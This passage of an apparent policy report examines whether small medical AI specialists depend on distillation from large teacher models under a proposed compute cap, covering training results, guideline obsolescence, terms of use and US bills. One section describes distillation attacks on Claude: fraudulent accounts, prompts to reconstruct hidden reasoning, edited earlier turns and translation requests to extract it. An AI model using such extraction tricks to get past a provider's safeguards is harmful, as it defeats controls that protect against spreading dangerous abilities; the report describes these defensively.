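| Qwen3-1.7B | About 50 | 62.6 |

Medical training halved the gap between the two backbones, to ten points. The better one scored nearly as well before medical training as the weaker one did after it.

The same is true of larger models. Liu, Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, both without special medical training, on nine medical tests. The older model averaged 63.4% and the newer one 72.9%. Turning Qwen3-32B into Fleming-R1-32B added only 2.5 points more. Some of the 9.5-point difference between the general models comes from reasoning, because the older one did not reason at length before answering.

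Only part of a backbone's advantage comes from its teachers. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on twice as much text as Qwen2.5, which should have helped by itself. Alibaba reports that, before post-training, Qwen3-4B performs about as well as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. By the usual formula, the two took about 8.6 × 10^23 and 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP. At the other sizes too, each Qwen3 model roughly matches a Qwen2.5 model that took similar compute. So the text written by older models did not obviously let Alibaba get more general ability out of the same compute. The Qwen3 models did do better in science, coding and reasoning, where Alibaba concentrated much of the model-written text. The comparison is loose because Qwen2.5's training text may also have been partly model-written.

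Post-training probably depends more on teachers. Alibaba found that distillation took less compute and worked better for its small models than the full four-stage process it used for the large ones. But it does not report medical scores for a small Qwen3 model that skipped distillation, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 63 points MedPsy started with came from distillation.

Much of the specialists' dependence on above-cap teachers is in the backbone, which helps the third premise. Anyone can download Qwen3-4B, whose weights already contain the effects of its teachers. A developer who lost access to every large model would still have that backbone and would lose only the ability to make another like it in the same way.

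### AlphaMed: exam answers instead of a teacher

It is easier to test whether developers could replace the medical teacher. In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a medical model called AlphaMed without any text from a stronger model. They used reinforcement learning on about 19,000 multiple-choice questions from the training portions of MedQA and MedMCQA, and needed only one pass through them. The model made eight attempts at each question and was rewarded only for the right final letter.

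The researchers used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 as backbones to allow a fair comparison with HuatuoGPT-o1. That specialist had learned from GPT-4o's reasoning before its own reinforcement learning. The averages below cover six medical tests.

| Model | Medical training | Average | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 50.8 | 13.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | GPT-4o's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 58.0 | 16.8 |
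| m1-7B | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 58.8 | 19.8 |
| AlphaMed-8B | Exam answers only | 61.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 63.5 | 21.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | GPT-4o's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 26.4 |
| AlphaMed-70B | Exam answers only | 72.2 | 32.6 |

AlphaMed beat both distilled models of its size on all six tests, including the four that none of its training questions came from. It also began to work through questions in numbered steps, although these steps did not affect its reward.

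Exam answers seem to have taught the model to use knowledge it already had rather than giving it new knowledge. Training on only 1,200 MedQA questions, which can contain few new facts, raised the average to about 59%, more than three-quarters of the full gain. In another test, the researchers trained only on questions that Llama had already answered correctly in all five attempts. The resulting model still beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on MedXpertQA, the hardest test. Liu, Wang and colleagues take this as a warning that current tests may not measure progress in reasoning very well. The results also suggest that this method can replace a teacher only when the backbone already has the knowledge.

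Large models also helped train AlphaMed's backbones. Meta has said it used its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, to improve the smaller ones during post-training. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, just under MIRI's cap, while the 405-billion-parameter model took nearly 4 × 10^25.

AlphaMed's results appear to conflict with Tether's finding that MedPsy did much better with imitation than without. The most likely explanation is the amount and quality of the teaching. AlphaMed beat HuatuoGPT-o1 and m1, but these are early distilled models, so the result does not show that training on exam answers can match training on 10 million worked answers from a strong medical model. MedPsy-4B scored 30.6% on MedXpertQA, well above AlphaMed-8B and close to AlphaMed-70B, which has more than 17 times as many parameters. The comparison is approximate because the two teams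 tested their models separately and started from different backbones. MedPsy also combined the two methods, following imitation with reinforcement learning on questions from AlphaMed's collection.

A larger gap in the evidence is that AlphaMed was tested only on multiple-choice questions, as its developers acknowledge. In Tether's comparison of teachers, the teacher mattered most for free-text health advice, which a program can't grade by checking an answer letter. AlphaMed's explanations could also contain false steps like those that Jiang and colleagues found, since the explanations didn't affect its reward.

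### Fleming-R1: a teacher for the small model only

Fleming-R1 shows how a stronger backbone can replace a medical teacher. Liu, Li and colleagues at the Chinese investment firm Ubiquant trained two versions. The smaller one started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to reason at length. A larger model, such as GPT-OSS-120B, received each question with its answer and wrote a short chain of reasoning connecting the two. On the hardest questions, it revised this reasoning by rechecking its assumptions and trying other explanations. The smaller version learned to imitate the reasoning and then went through two rounds of reinforcement learning.

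The team used no teacher for the larger version, because Qwen3-32B could already reason well. It had learned to reason partly from QwQ-32B's traces.

| Average on nine tests (%) | Fleming-R1-7B | Fleming-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 55.4 | 72.9 |
| After the teacher's reasoning | 58.5 | Skipped |
| After first reinforcement learning | 61.2 | 74.5 |
| After second reinforcement learning | 63.4 | 75.4 |

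The teacher's reasoning accounted for 3.1 of the small model's 7.9-point gain, or about 39%. In MedPsy, imitation accounted for about 84% of the gain on closed-ended tests. The difference may be due to how much each team used its teacher. The larger Fleming-R1 did not train on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, but it finished within half a point of that model's 75.8% average.

These gains did not extend to JMED, the only one of the nine tests that comes from conversations between doctors and patients. The small model's score fell from 59.2% to 54.4% after it imitated the teacher, then recovered to 59.6% after reinforcement learning. The large model's score fell slightly overall, from 69.3% to 68.7%.

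Fleming-R1-32B had some outside help. To make new questions without relying on a teacher's knowledge, a program collected facts about more than 100,000 medical concepts from Wikipedia, linked them in a graph, and hid parts of it, with an emphasis on rare diseases and uncommon drugs. However, the team also had a strong model, such as GPT-4, attempt every question five times, and flagged those it always got wrong so that people could check the answer key. A developer could use a weaker model or more people for this job, but would probably let more errors through.

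### Other substitutes

Baichuan-M3 is a recent example of self-distillation, in which a model learns from versions of itself. Dou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of one starting model, one to question patients, another to give health advice, and a third for general reasoning and following instructions. They then merged the copies' skills into a single student in two steps.

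In the first step, the student imitated text saved from the copies, but with a restriction. Training raised the probability of a token only where the student gave it a lower probability than the teacher did:

Loss at one token = −log S(w | c) if S(w | c) < T(w | c), and 0 otherwise

Here S and T are again the student's and teacher's probabilities. The rule stops the student from becoming more certain than its teacher because of a single sample. Compared with unrestricted imitation, it raised the HealthBench Hard score from 33.2 to 38.5 and hardly changed the score for questioning patients. In the second step, the student wrote its own replies, and training combined the copies' probabilities with rewards for doing the task well.

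Self-distillation replaces the larger teacher, but the new information has to come from somewhere else, in this case from simulated patients, searches of medical sources, and marking criteria that a program drafted and human experts approved. The finished model scored 65.1 on HealthBench in the team's own tests, against 63.3 for GPT-5.2. Dou and colleagues say they could repeat the process using the merged model as the starting point for new copies, but they do not report results from a second round. If further rounds kept working, each generation would teach the next, which would weaken renewal dependence considerably.

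The Goedel provers used self-generated problems and Lean-checked proofs to replace human problem writers and, eventually, the teacher that solved the problems. But they were built on Qwen3 models, which large models had already influenced.

Books and experts can also replace part of what a teacher supplies. Kim and colleagues took medical knowledge from textbooks but still used a large model to turn it into chains of reasoning. AlphaMed benefited more from exam questions written by experts than from questions a program had generated from research abstracts. Doubling a set of 1,200 MedQA questions raised its average score on six tests by 0.9 points, while doubling a set of the generated questions did not raise it. A developer without a strong teacher would therefore do well to pay doctors to write questions with reliable answers, which costs much less than paying them to write out full reasoning.

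The teacher could also be below the cap. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* found that small general models can learn from such teachers during pre-training. For medical post-training, Qwen3-30B-A3B is an obvious candidate.

| | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (below MIRI's cap) | 65.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (above MIRI's cap) | 71.1 | 85.7 |

On these science and mathematics tests, the below-cap model's lead over Qwen3-4B is between half and two-thirds as large as the flagship's, so a small student should be able to learn from it. But Alibaba distilled this model from its larger ones too. So although a good teacher can fit under MIRI's cap, this model doesn't show that developers could have made one without using models above it.

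| Substitute | What it replaces | Large models still involved | Was the backbone already distilled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answers (AlphaMed) | The teacher's reasoning | None in medical training | Partly, from Llama 3.1 405B |
| Exam answers and an encyclopedia (Fleming-R1-32B) | The teacher's reasoning and some questions | A strong model checked the answer key | Partly, from QwQ-32B |
| Trained copies of itself (Baichuan-M3) | A larger teacher | GPT-5 helped to build the fact checker | Partly, from QwQ-32B |
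| Self-made problems (Goedel provers) | Problem writers, later the teacher | A 671-billion-parameter teacher at the start | Yes |
| Small teachers (*Strong Teacher Not Needed?*) | A large teacher | None as teachers | No, trained from scratch |

Every medical model in the table depends on a large model at some stage. The successful substitutes replace the last medical teacher but still use a backbone that was developed with large models. That is enough for developers who can keep using today's backbones, as MIRI's draft would allow. It is much weaker evidence that developers could succeed if they had to start again without any above-cap model or text from one.

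### Does a stronger teacher make a better student?

Renewal dependence matters only if better teachers produce better students. Vitabile and colleagues chose Baichuan-M3 because they assumed that a teacher's ability limits its student's. Often it does, but something else may hold a student back long before it reaches that limit.

Alibaba's experiment with on-policy distillation gives an idea of how much of a teacher's ability a small model fails to learn. Alibaba does not say whether Qwen3-32B or its larger flagship model taught the 8-billion-parameter student. If the teacher was Qwen3-32B, the student closed about 73% of the gap to its teacher that remained after imitation on AIME 2024, and about 60% on GPQA-Diamond. If it was the flagship, the figures are about 63% and 50%.

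These gaps may remain because the students need more training, in which case a frozen teacher would stay useful for some time. Or the students may be too small to learn the rest, in which case a better teacher would not help them much. The second explanation is consistent with the scaling law of Busbridge and colleagues, which predicts that a small student eventually stops benefiting as its teacher improves. In either case, a small specialist would lose less if teachers stopped improving than the gap between old and new general models suggests.

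Comparisons between teachers give mixed results. DeepSeek-R1 scores about 38% on MedXpertQA and GPT-4o about 30%, but the small models that learned from them, m1-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, differ by less than a point in Liu, Wang and colleagues' average over six tests. The two small models also differ in backbone and training method, either of which could hide an effect of the teacher. When Jiang and colleagues kept the student the same, the stronger teacher produced a larger gain in accuracy. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that strong teachers helped mainly by supplying more correct examples.

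That last finding suggests that better teachers will matter most for rare and difficult cases and for open-ended advice. Rejection sampling can make up for a mediocre teacher on exam questions with known answers, but it helps much less when the teacher never gets a question right or when only a doctor could judge the reply. Reinforcement learning on exam answers is also a poor replacement for a better teacher in these areas.

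## What happens when the teacher is frozen, closed off or withdrawn

A specialist starts to go out of date when its training ends. By the time its developers want to update it, the teacher may be frozen, meaning it still runs but nobody improves it. The teacher's owner may have forbidden customers to train on its answers, or a government may have ordered it off the market. Developers can still supply new medical facts in all of these cases, which makes that part of the argument's third premise fairly secure. They have no equally reliable way to improve the specialist's reasoning, and those who rely on a closed commercial teacher can lose it at short notice.

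### How quickly medical knowledge ages

Medical advice mostly goes out of date over years, not months. In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001) compared 17 guidelines from an American government agency with newer evidence. Seven needed a major update and six a minor one. The researchers estimated that half of such guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years.

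A guideline can contain dozens of recommendations, and many of them are still valid when the guideline as a whole is out of date. Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues (2014), in *The validity of recommendations from clinical guidelines*, found that about one recommendation in five was out of date after three years. If a fifth of the remaining valid recommendations went out of date every three years, about 31% of the original set would be out of date after five years and a little over half after ten. Recommendations in fast-moving fields such as cancer treatment probably go out of date faster.

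Doctors also learn about some of a drug's dangers only after it is approved. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 treatments. About a third later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal from the market, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety notice. The first event typically came about four years after approval, so a specialist model trained in a drug's first year would often have no information about it.

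In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight language models on 512 questions on which systematic reviews of the evidence had changed their conclusions over time. All eight relied on outdated knowledge to some degree. Because the questions were chosen for their changed answers, the result doesn't measure how often an ordinary patient would get outdated advice. It suggests that adding new text to a model's training may not be enough to correct this, because the older conclusion may still appear on many more pages.

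### Three ways to update advice about aspirin

In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises American doctors on prevention, left it to doctors and their patients to decide whether someone in their sixties with a raised risk of heart disease should start taking low-dose aspirin every day. In 2022 the panel advised against starting at 60 or older because the risk of bleeding cancels out the benefit.

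If a specialist and its teacher both stopped learning in 2021, their medical advice could be out of date in the same way. For example, a 62-year-old woman with a raised risk of heart disease, but no heart disease so far, might ask whether to start taking aspirin to prevent it. Either model would probably tell her that it depends on her preferences and her risk of bleeding, but the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends against starting aspirin for this purpose at her age.

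The quickest repair is retrieval, which doesn't change the specialist's weights. The hospital keeps a library of current guidelines, and a program searches it whenever a question comes in. Here the program would find the 2022 recommendation and insert it above the woman's question for the specialist to read before answering. The hospital can add a guideline the day it comes out, without a teacher. Someone has to remove or label superseded documents, or the search may return the 2016 version. The specialist also has to follow the retrieved document when it conflicts with what the specialist learned in training.

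Alternatively, the developer can keep training the specialist on new documents, using the same next-token loss as in imitation. One pass over the 2022 recommendation would probably achieve little. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a fact must appear many times in training for a model to store it well, and the specialist may have been trained on thousands of web pages containing the older advice. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of training with retrieval, using general models. Retrieval did better, both for new facts and for facts the models had already been trained on. Training worked better when the data included many paraphrases of each fact.

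A frozen teacher can write those paraphrases. The developer gives it the 2022 recommendation and asks for, say, 200 lessons:

- a case like the 62-year-old woman's
- a case of a man of 55, for whom the panel still leaves the decision open
- an exam question on the same point
- an explanation of why bleeding matters more with age

The teacher doesn't need to know the new advice already, because it only has to read and rewrite the document. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea outside medicine. GPT-4 Turbo turned 265 articles and books into several hundred times as much text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this text then answered about 56% of questions about the originals from memory, up from about 39%. Training on the originals alone did not help.

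MedPsy's developers would need to change their recipe to update it this way, because they had Baichuan-M3 answer each question from its own knowledge, without the web page that had inspired the question. A teacher frozen in 2021 would repeat the 2016 advice across the training examples, and the student would learn it more thoroughly. Rejection sampling would also discard a correct new answer if the answer key came from an old exam. The developer therefore has to show the teacher the new document and correct the key. Two earlier results are encouraging. Kimi K3 wrote useful explanations of chemical reactions once it had the products, and RaDaR's training data included DeepSeek-R1's reasoning towards diagnoses that DeepSeek-R1 had first missed.

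Compute limits are unlikely to prevent these updates. Two hundred lessons of 500 tokens on each of 10,000 changed recommendations would total a billion tokens. Training a 4-billion-parameter student on them would take about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, so a developer could do this more than 400 times before reaching the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft requires approval. The draft would also allow light retraining of the teacher, so a developer with access to its weights could teach it some of the new facts.

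### New facts and better reasoning

Suppose a man of 67 who has taken aspirin for ten years asks the specialist whether he should stop. The 2022 recommendation covers starting aspirin, so it doesn't settle his question. A weaker model might still advise him to stop because the page contains the words "against" and "60 years or older". A better one would distinguish stopping from starting, check with him whether he has ever had a heart attack or a bleeding ulcer, and take his answers into account. Retrieval gives both models the same page, so it can't remove this difference in how they use it.

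General models show the same limit. In Artificial Analysis's test on long medical records, even the best model usually fails, although the record contains all the necessary information.

The next improvement in reasoning is therefore much of what developers lose when the teacher is frozen. Some of GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional may come from knowledge that a specialist could look up, but probably not all of it. Without a new teacher, developers can still seek gains through reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, more attempts per question, or self-distillation of the kind Baichuan used. These methods have worked for a round or two, but there is no evidence yet that they could keep a specialist improving for ten years at the rate new teachers would have allowed.

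### Terms of use and hidden reasoning

Even a teacher that keeps improving may be of little use to a hospital if its owner won't let customers train models on its output. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It isn't obvious whether a hospital's model for rare diseases competes with a general chatbot, but OpenAI has a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians, so the hospital would be wise to ask first. Developers do sometimes permit distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that OpenAI and some other developers offer business customers tools for distilling custom models.

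Breaking these terms is usually a matter between the customer and the company. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reviews the other options under American law. Copyright doesn't cover a model's answers, because an AI system can't be an author. Trade secret law is a poor fit because anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021, breaking a website's terms has not generally counted as computer crime, though getting around a ban with false accounts might. A university that used an account in its own name to train on a chatbot's answers would therefore be more likely to lose the account than to be prosecuted.

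Companies can also withhold a model's full reasoning, which is the most useful part of its output. Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Summaries therefore keep much of the value, at least for programming. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for medicine. OctoMed's developers compared full reasoning with bare answers on MedQA and found a far larger difference.

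### Anthropic's measures of February and October 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some exchanges, Claude was asked to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. In others, it was asked to grade answers, and such grades can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

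Anthropic responded with programs that look for such patterns and with stricter checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the types of account that distillers had most often abused. A university laboratory would naturally use an educational account, and a young medical company would naturally use a start-up account.

By October the company had gone further. It estimates in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. 许 describes the main ones:

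- New accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation with some models, a trick that distillers had used to draw out hidden reasoning.
- Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
- A two-stage filter blocks attempts to extract reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since late September customers pay for requests that the filter blocks.

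Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts and says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

A legitimate medical project can look a lot like an attack. The signs Anthropic lists are very large volume in a few areas, repetitive prompts, and content that is valuable for training. MedPsy's recipe fits this description closely, with 10.2 million worked answers in one field, about three times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to Moonshot. Tether avoided the problem by running an open-weight teacher itself. A hospital that wanted to use the same recipe with Claude would first need an agreement with Anthropic.

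Wrongly blocked requests should be a smaller problem. Anthropic puts the filter's false-positive rate below 0.1%, which on 10.2 million requests would mean at most about 10,000 errors. But the rate could be higher for a hospital's repetitive requests than for ordinary traffic.

Hidden interference could do more damage. Anthropic's notice about Fable 5, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes hidden safeguards against using the model to develop competitors. They reduce the model's effectiveness, for example by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Few hospitals are likely to be affected, but an affected hospital could unknowingly train its specialist on deliberately weakened answers. The obvious precaution is for doctors to check a random sample of the teacher's answers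 throughout the project, not only at the start.

### Teachers that refuse questions about biology

The same notice mentions separate safeguards for biology and chemistry that are visible to the user. It implies that Fable 5 hands some requests in these fields to a different model. Such safeguards exist because knowledge of dangerous germs and poisons can help someone make a weapon, but doctors need some of that knowledge too. An infectious disease specialist has to know how anthrax spreads and what its toxins do to the body, and a poisons unit has to know how nerve agents work.

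A developer who sends millions of questions to a guarded teacher may therefore end up with gaps in the data, or with weaker answers from the substitute model. The gaps would be mostly in subjects such as toxicology and infectious disease. They would barely affect an overall exam score, because few exam questions cover these subjects. Before training, the developer can count refusals by subject and fill the gaps using textbooks, experts or another teacher. Some companies also relax safeguards for vetted researchers, though permission to ask questions does not necessarily include permission to train on the answers.

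These safeguards should matter little for ordinary medicine, such as heart disease or diabetes. Some research is harder to accommodate, because a university that wants a specialist in designing vaccines or engineering viruses would be asking for the knowledge that the safeguards restrict. It might reasonably have to accept supervision in return.

### Bills before Congress

The best-known American bill on distillation is the U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Its stated purpose is to keep foreign adversaries from extracting the key features of closed, American-owned models, and it would not stop a hospital from training a specialist model. Federal agencies would identify foreign entities that extract these features, and those entities would face export controls and sanctions, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring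 American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The office expects the bill to affect very few people.

A House committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April. The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), lists passage by the full House as pending. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

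*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes two other proposals that could reach further into medicine because they cover models or software built on Chinese models. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would produce only voluntary standards. None of the bills below had become law when these accounts appeared.

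| Bill | What it would do | Effect on medical specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Sanction foreign entities that illicitly extract American models | Little direct effect on American hospitals |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have a federal agency define "distillation attack" and write voluntary standards | Depends on the definition |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bar federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them | Could exclude Qwen-based specialists from federal hospitals |
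| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Bar the Department of Defense from using listed Chinese models and models distilled from them | Could exclude them from military hospitals |

MedPsy, for example, has a backbone from Alibaba, which the Senate bill names, and its teacher almost certainly began as an Alibaba model too. The FIREWALL Act has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research, but Zhou mentions none for medicine. A federal veterans' hospital might therefore have to do without MedPsy, even though the model can run offline, with no connection to China.

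### Do open-weight teachers fill the gap?

Open-weight models are good enough teachers for much of medicine. They were the main teachers for MedPsy, Resonance, QED-Nano and the Goedel provers, and for OctoMed's text. Developers can also get an open-weight teacher's full reasoning and its probabilities for every token, which are usually unavailable from a closed one. The open-weight Baichuan-M3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on HealthBench in its own developers' tests, so a student of Baichuan-M3 need not be much worse at ordinary health advice than a student of a closed model. The gap between open and closed teachers is probably wider for reading medical images, for which OctoMed's developers used GPT-4o, and for the hardest clinical requests.

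However, the supply of new open-weight teachers may depend on closed ones. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy. The six include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which together made most of the teachers and backbones behind the specialists discussed so far. If the agencies are right and Anthropic's defences hold, future open-weight teachers and their students will improve more slowly.

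Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, as AsiaOne reports, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek makes some of China's strongest models, although Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to it than to the other two companies. Anthropic saw only the traffic to its own models, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

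American developers also distill Chinese models. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight ones, according to Interconnects. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports a similar claim by China's commerce ministry about many American companies. A few American alternatives exist, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Beam, which the start-up Reflection AI released in October. Beam has 501 billion parameters, but Reflection AI built it mainly for programming. According to Interconnects, there is no immediate substitute for the Chinese models, and a new one would need at least six months to become widely used.

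### Should companies be able to forbid it?

Supporters of restriction argue that distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the safeguards around them. Anthropic's models refuse to help with biological weapons, but a student trained on their answers to other questions may not refuse. If the student's developer releases the weights, nobody can add the safeguards afterwards. One supporter, Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that distillation also lets a rival follow American companies for 5 to 10% of their spending, which weakens the reason to invest in research.

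Supporters of the rules also argue that they can spare legitimate users. CNAS defines "adversarial" distillation as large-scale extraction through unauthorised access, on behalf of a foreign adversary or a company under its jurisdiction. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that endorses the Model Theft Act, says the bill separates such extraction from lawful distillation. Definitions like these would not cover a hospital in Ohio that distils a specialist cancer model with permission.

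Critics doubt that the line will stay so clear. 何 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, writes that some experts think the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies write and can change at any time. They would prefer a definition that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and that explicitly protects open-source work and safety research. According to Interconnects, Western academics and small companies are likely to lose most if vague rules make open-weight models risky to use, since they can't afford lawyers or a large training run of their own. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, adds that Washington treats Chinese companies' training on American models' output as an attack, even though it calls American companies' training on the world's writing fair use.

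The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Nearly everyone quoted here accepts that companies may ban fraudulent accounts and protect hidden reasoning, and Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method. A rule limited to fraud and evasion would do medicine little harm, because a hospital has no need to hide who it is. A general right for companies to control what others learn from their models' answers would do much more harm, because a handful of companies could then decide which specialist models exist. The safety argument doesn't require such a right in most of medicine, since a model that specializes in diabetes or reading X-rays has little to do with weapons.

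### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

A closed teacher can be withdrawn quickly. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to halt foreign use of its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Anthropic took both models off the market on 12 June and restored them on 1 July. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, calls this use of export controls unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, sees the episode as part of a new de facto licensing system whose rules the government has not published.

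During the withdrawal, a clinic running MedPsy on its own computers could have kept using it, while a clinic that sent its questions to Fable would have needed another model the same day. Specialists have this advantage even if they aren't as good as the models they replace.

For developers in the middle of training, the effect would have depended on their method. A team using plain imitation that had collected half its answers by 12 June would have kept them, and could have waited or trained on what it had. With on-policy distillation, training would have stopped at once, because the teacher has to score each new attempt. Switching to another teacher can also hurt results, as Tether found when mixing two teachers' answers made its student's health advice worse.

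Most projects could have absorbed the nineteen-day interruption. A permanent withdrawal, which Miotti's treaty would require for every model above its threshold, would be much harder to absorb. Open-weight teachers would remain available after a ban on sales because people all over the world have copies, but the treaty would make it illegal to keep them.

### What a saved data set preserves

A developer who permanently loses access to a teacher still has the outputs it collected. In one of the papers that Reuters reviewed, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller model translate them. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. They could train any later base model on the same examples without querying o1 again. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the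 attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

How much distillation can continue without the teacher depends on what the developer saved. The sizes below are estimates for MedPsy's 10.2 million examples, at an average of 900 tokens each.

| Saved from the teacher | Approximate size | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 40 gigabytes | Imitation, on any backbone |
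| Text and the 16 likeliest tokens at each position | 0.9 terabytes | Approximate matching of probabilities |
| Text and probabilities for the whole vocabulary | 2.8 petabytes | Full matching of probabilities |

The text would fit on a cheap memory stick and the 16 most likely tokens on an ordinary hard drive, but storing the full probabilities would take a small data centre. None of these archives would allow on-policy distillation.

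Saved answers also go out of date. An archive from 2021, for example, would contain the old advice about aspirin. If developers record the date and source of every example, they can find and replace the affected ones when a guideline changes. They should also keep the questions that the teacher got wrong, since a later teacher or a doctor may be able to answer them.

Anyone who expects a teacher to be withdrawn can stockpile its outputs in advance. Generating MedPsy's data took about 8,000 chip-hours, or roughly $40,000 at $5 an hour. At that rate, ten times as much data would cost about $400,000. Miotti's treaty bans systems above its threshold but, on a plain reading, not the text they have already generated, so the stockpile would remain legal to use.

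The saved teacher outputs cover only the questions that someone thought to ask. An archive from 2019, however large, would have contained nothing about COVID-19. For new topics, developers would have to rely on retrieval and on a smaller model to turn new papers into training examples. Qwen3-30B-A3B falls below a training compute cap of 10^24 FLOP and may well be good enough for that, because rewriting a document takes less skill than solving a hard case. But it would be a poor replacement for the lost teacher in the early weeks of an epidemic, when papers conflict and doctors most need help deciding which to believe.

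## Whether distillation defeats the purpose of a cap

The case for specialists depends on small models learning a great deal from large ones, but a compute cap is effective only if small training runs produce modest models. The argument's fourth premise, that building a specialist does not defeat the cap's purpose, probably holds for a medical specialist distilled from a model that people are already allowed to use. The premise is much weaker for a general-purpose model distilled from a secret or specially exempted one, and developers could make both with the same methods.

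### The objection

The objection has three steps.

1. A cap limits training compute because compute roughly tracks ability, and regulators can measure it before a model exists.
2. A distilled student has more ability than its own training compute suggests.
3. A cap that ignores the teacher therefore lets through more ability than its drafters intended.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives two conditions for a cap to work. Training an advanced model must require large clusters of chips that governments can monitor, and models small enough to fit under the cap must stay harmless. Distillation threatens the second condition. Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if someone could modify it into a harmful one, so a distilled model might violate this condition even if it is harmless on release.

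A cap would also give developers more reason to distil. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Companies with little compute look for other ways to keep up, and a low cap would put every company in that position.

How much the third step matters depends on what the cap is for. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence. It hopes that the level of ability it considers unacceptable is above that of the best existing models, but does not know how far above. If so, students that only catch up with those models would not defeat MIRI's aim. Distillation would be a greater concern for a government that wanted a cap to protect jobs, since even small improvements could matter.

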